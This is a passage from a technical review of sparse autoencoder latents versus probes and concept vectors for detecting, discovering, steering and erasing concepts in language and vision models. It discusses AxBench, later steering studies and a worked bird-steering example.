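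For each value of each variable, such as "Mary" as the answer, the researchers computed a difference in means by subtracting the average activation over all sentences from the average over sentences with that value. Adding the vectors for a sentence's three values to the overall average gives an approximate activation. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Mike's. The edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did when given the real activation for the sentence with Mike. Unlike classification accuracy, this tests whether the dictionary separates variables that the model uses.

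The autoencoders could use different units from the labelled dictionary, so Makelov and colleagues searched for the best edit that removed one latent and added another. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order would pass this test without separating anything. To catch that, they measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed:

weight of latent i = zᵢdᵢ·(ĥ − μ) / ‖ĥ − μ‖²

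where zᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ its dictionary column, ĥ the reconstruction and μ the decoder's constant. The weights of all active latents sum to 1. If three perpendicular latents contributed equally, replacing one would remove a weight of 1/3, while replacing a latent for the whole combination would remove 1.

Standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty did markedly worse than the labelled dictionary. Gated and especially TopK autoencoders came close to it, mainly when the search could use any active latent, but did less well when latents had to be chosen by how well they detected the variable. The setting was favourable because these autoencoders were trained on sentences from the task itself, and the TopK version had exactly three active latents, one for each variable. L1 autoencoders did even worse when trained on general text. The result shows that learning without labels can separate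 known variables in a narrow domain, but doing so with a dictionary for all text is harder.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that latents are often worse for known concepts, but argue that their strength is in discovering unknown ones. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe. An autoencoder instead gives them a list of candidates, which they can search for those that predict an outcome or are active during a task.

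In the first example, Movva and colleagues studied which news headlines attract readers. They trained an autoencoder on vectors for the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model directly, and people rated them more helpful. In the second example, Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was already active, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this.

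An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it in a monitor. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines for protests directly and test the idea without the latent. This check catches false hypotheses but not missing ones. Researchers may never consider a concept if it has no latent or if another latent has absorbed part of it, and different training seeds can produce different lists of hypotheses.

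Smith and colleagues used latents to notice that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training their probes, so the autoencoder contributed to their dense probe's excellent score. But Kantamneni and colleagues found comparable flaws in their own datasets by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest. Autoencoders should therefore be compared with simple methods for discovery as well as for detection.

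The problem of related concepts also arises in discovery. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that if the "rabbit" latent had fired on all animals, it would have been hard to tell whether the model had planned the rhyme.

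## Steering with latents and with concept directions

A latent that detects a concept less well than a probe could still be better at steering what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on the same concepts, and latents did badly at each. Later studies raised latents' steering scores considerably, mainly by selecting latents more carefully. But a high steering score is weak evidence that a method separates overlapping concepts, because a method can make a model write about birds when asked and also introduce other concepts.

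### AxBench

Wu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website whose descriptions of Gemma Scope latents are mostly written by language models. Every concept therefore has a latent that supposedly represents it, which should favour autoencoders, but a wrong description counts against the latent.

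For each concept, the supervised methods trained on 72 responses that contained it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model. The detection test also included harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense, such as a mention of a construction crane when the concept was about birds.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while each method pushed it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

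score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five instructions and scored it on the other five. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning that edits activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetuning with small added weight matrices) | – | 0.615 |
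| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector per concept) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer scores at least 1 if it contains the concept, stays on the subject and reads fluently, so the latents' average of 0.165 means that at most one answer in six did all three. For differences in means, at most one in four did. Differences in means clearly outperformed latents in the earlier layers, but only slightly in layer 31 of the larger model (0.158 against 0.140).

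The probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors. Using labels to choose latents raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Many Neuronpedia descriptions evidently belonged to latents that were not the best detectors of the concept described. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

ReFT-r1 shows that a single vector can do much better. It trains the vector to make the sample responses more probable when added to the activations, so the training uses the vector's effect on the output. The difference in means and the probe are derived only from activations.

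### Latents that detect and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, which shows what the latent detects but may not show much about how it affects the model's output. Arad and colleagues score each latent separately for detection and for its effect on the output.

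Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the latent's dictionary column favours most when one multiplies it directly by the model's unembeddings. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the *output score*, the researchers raise the latent sharply while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of the 20 tokens then ranks highest among possible next words. If that token has rank k and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

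P = (1 − k/V) p

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. With a vocabulary as large as Gemma's, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds to the latent's favourite word.

One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary", so it had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified it, the model repeated "school", as though continuing after "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

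In a sample of 6,800 latents from the two Gemma models, latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
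| Latents in the rerun, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents in the rerun with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Part of the reported two- to threefold improvement came from the rerun, before any latents were selected. In layer 31 the rerun accounts for three quarters of the gain, perhaps because the instructions were different or the judge was inconsistent. Selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. The higher average also leaves out concepts whose latents failed the test, whereas the ReFT-r1 average covers all 500.

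The output score depends on one favoured token, so it can't detect side effects. A latent that promotes "bird" and "fish" together could still get a high score. In the experiment with controlled correlations, choosing latents by their effect on the output made the effects larger but not more selective.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, and that adding split latents similar to a probe's direction can help. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthened all of an image's active latents in CLIP, which raised classification accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points. Steering with latents from similar images, sorted by their true labels, raised it by up to 21.4 points. The same procedure without an autoencoder gained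 20.2 points in that case, so most of the gain came from the labels.

### Choosing latents with labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report results that partly reverse AxBench's conclusion. They replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They computed the share of each post's tokens on which a latent fired, then measured how well that share predicted each tag. After dropping rare tags, as well as latents with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

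In Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored 0.60 in layer 20 and 0.58 in layer 31. Prompting still steered better. The method also worked in layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used while developing it, but it did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the gain came from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with short tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions. But selecting latents helped too, since the chosen latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, as did using autoencoders that were less sparse. Jørgensen and Hansen also present tuning strengths separately as a departure from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept too.

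Labels helped here but not in AxBench, probably because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the concepts that had a good latent. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents steer well and that researchers can use labels to find them. But they did not compute differences in means for the same tags, so their result does not show that latents beat other supervised methods.

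One of their examples also shows how much the score depends on a concept's label. With the latent for "ornithology" turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for the concept, though it would presumably have passed if the label had been "birds".

### What happens to neighbouring concepts

AxBench can't reveal leakage between closely related concepts. Its harder negatives excluded any meaning that overlapped with the concept or was a special case of it. The steering judge checked only for the requested concept, so a vector for "animal" that always produced text about birds could get a full score.

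Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, measured side effects directly, though in image models and for removing concepts instead of adding them. If w is a concept's vector, scaled to length 1, they replace the representation h with

h − (w·h)w

Removing a concept from an image that lacks it should change nothing. *Collateral damage* is the accuracy that a separate classifier loses on such images. For the celebrity photographs in CelebA, the classifier predicts whether the person is male, and the concepts are 39 other attributes. The researchers also checked how well each attribute's vector still detected it after they had removed another attribute, and recorded the worst case. These are the averages for DINOv2:

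| Vector | Detection (AUC) | Highest cosine with another concept | AUC kept in the worst case | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.17 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.82 | 82% | 15.3 |
| Difference in means of latent values, decoded | 0.83 | 0.84 | 81% | 16.2 |
| 16 latents chosen with labels | 0.85 | 0.64 | 79% | 0.42 |
| Latents weighted by how well each detects the concept | 0.81 | 1.00 | 62% | 0.01 |

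The support vector machine is a linear classifier, like the probes in earlier sections. The third row is almost the same as the second because the decoder is linear. Decoding the difference between two mean latent vectors gives the difference between the mean reconstructions, so the autoencoder has not separated any concepts.

The method in the last row does the least damage but separates concepts worst. Its vectors for different attributes are nearly identical, and removing another attribute lowers its AUC to about 0.81 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50, which is chance. The damage is low only because the shared direction matters little for predicting sex. Low damage on one task therefore doesn't show that steering leaves other concepts unaffected.

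The gap between the first two rows follows from the geometry of overlap. Suppose that h = xu + yv, where u and v are the two concepts' directions, with length 1 and cosine c. One can remove the first concept's own direction, u, or the readout direction that ignores the second concept, which is proportional to u − cv:

| Direction removed | Result if the first concept is absent (x = 0) | Result if it is present |
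|---|---|---|
| u | y(v − cu) | y(v − cu) |
| Readout direction | yv | (y + cx)v |

Removing u erases the first concept completely but also changes inputs that never contained it. Removing the readout direction instead leaves those inputs unchanged, but some of the first concept's strength remains and adds to the second's. The collateral damage metric measures only the change to inputs without the first concept, so it favours classifiers. In CelebA, the difference in means has a further disadvantage, because its vectors for beards and neckties will include some of the direction for "male".

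Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same images with and without a watermark that misleads the classifier, so the two groups differed only in the watermark. With SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, removing the difference in means left 11% and 19% of the lost accuracy unrecovered in two cases, while removing the support vector machine's direction left 39% and 69%. The support vector machine's direction was again better for detecting the concept but worse for erasing it, as expected from the last column of the table above.

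### One latent, many effects on the output

Removing a latent always moves the activation along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the text depending on the prompt, even if the latent's dictionary column is perfectly placed. When Hoang and colleagues removed single latents, they very rarely found a consistent effect.

Few latents had a single consistent output direction. Among those that help determine a city's country and were active in enough prompts to judge, the counts were 5 of 7,715 in a ReLU autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in a TopK autoencoder and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Between 14% and 36% had some simpler structure, usually a few directions. Among latents involved in copying and similar tasks, 3 of 239 had a single consistent direction. These latents do affect the model's performance. Removing nine of them from the TopK autoencoder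 cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 94% on average.

Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for "France" could favour "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another. However, their criterion is strict because it compares changes over the whole vocabulary. A latent could fail it and still reliably promote the few words a user cares about. They also studied only removal, in one layer of a small model.

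### Steering towards birds

We can calculate the exact effect of adding the animal and bird vectors from Gemma's output space at the final layer, because no later computation can alter it. The bird vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular remainder, so adding the bird vector also adds the whole animal vector. Adding the remainder alone adds only what distinguishes birds from other animals.

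With the illustrative lengths of 6 and 8, suppose that we add a sixteenth of each vector. In the ideal case, the animal vector raises the scores of "owl" and "dog" by 2.25 each. The bird vector raises "owl" by 4 and leaves "dog" unchanged. The remainder raises "owl" by 1.75 and lowers "dog" by 2.25. None of them changes "spoon". The table shows the resulting probabilities for two invented contexts in which these are the only possible words:

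| Context and edit | owl | dog | spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, no steering | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Kitchen, animal vector | 10% | 41% | 49% |
| Kitchen, bird vector | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| Kitchen, remainder | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| Pet shelter, no steering | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Pet shelter, animal vector | 8% | 92% | 0.2% |
| Pet shelter, bird vector | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Pet shelter, remainder | 80% | 16% | 3% |

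The bird vector and the remainder change the odds of "owl" against "dog" by the same factor, about 55, because they differ only by the animal vector, which affects all animals equally. Their effects differ only in the total probability of an animal. In the kitchen, the bird vector raises it from 10% to 57%, while the remainder raises it only to 12%.

The full bird vector is suited to adding birds to a text about something else, because the animal content it adds is wanted too. The remainder, which leaves out that shared animal content, suits a text that is already about animals, when only the kind should change. For replacing one particular kind with another, such as mammals with birds, the difference between their two vectors is more direct, because it also removes what is specific to mammals. For adding more animals of any kind, only the animal vector is suitable, because it keeps the balance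 between owls and dogs.

To suppress birds, we can similarly subtract either the bird vector or the remainder. Subtracting the bird vector makes birds less likely without changing the odds of dogs relative to spoons. Subtracting the remainder replaces birds with other animals. In the real model these edits would be less precise, because adding the bird vector probably also makes "dog" a little more likely.

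The effect of raising a latent labelled "bird" depends on whether it has absorbed "animal". If it has, raising it adds the full bird vector and can introduce an owl into a text about a kitchen. Otherwise, raising it adds only the part that distinguishes birds from other animals, and one would have to raise the animal latent as well. Both kinds of bird latent could fire on exactly the same texts and have the same description, so a person would have to steer a text that isn't about animals to find out which kind they had.
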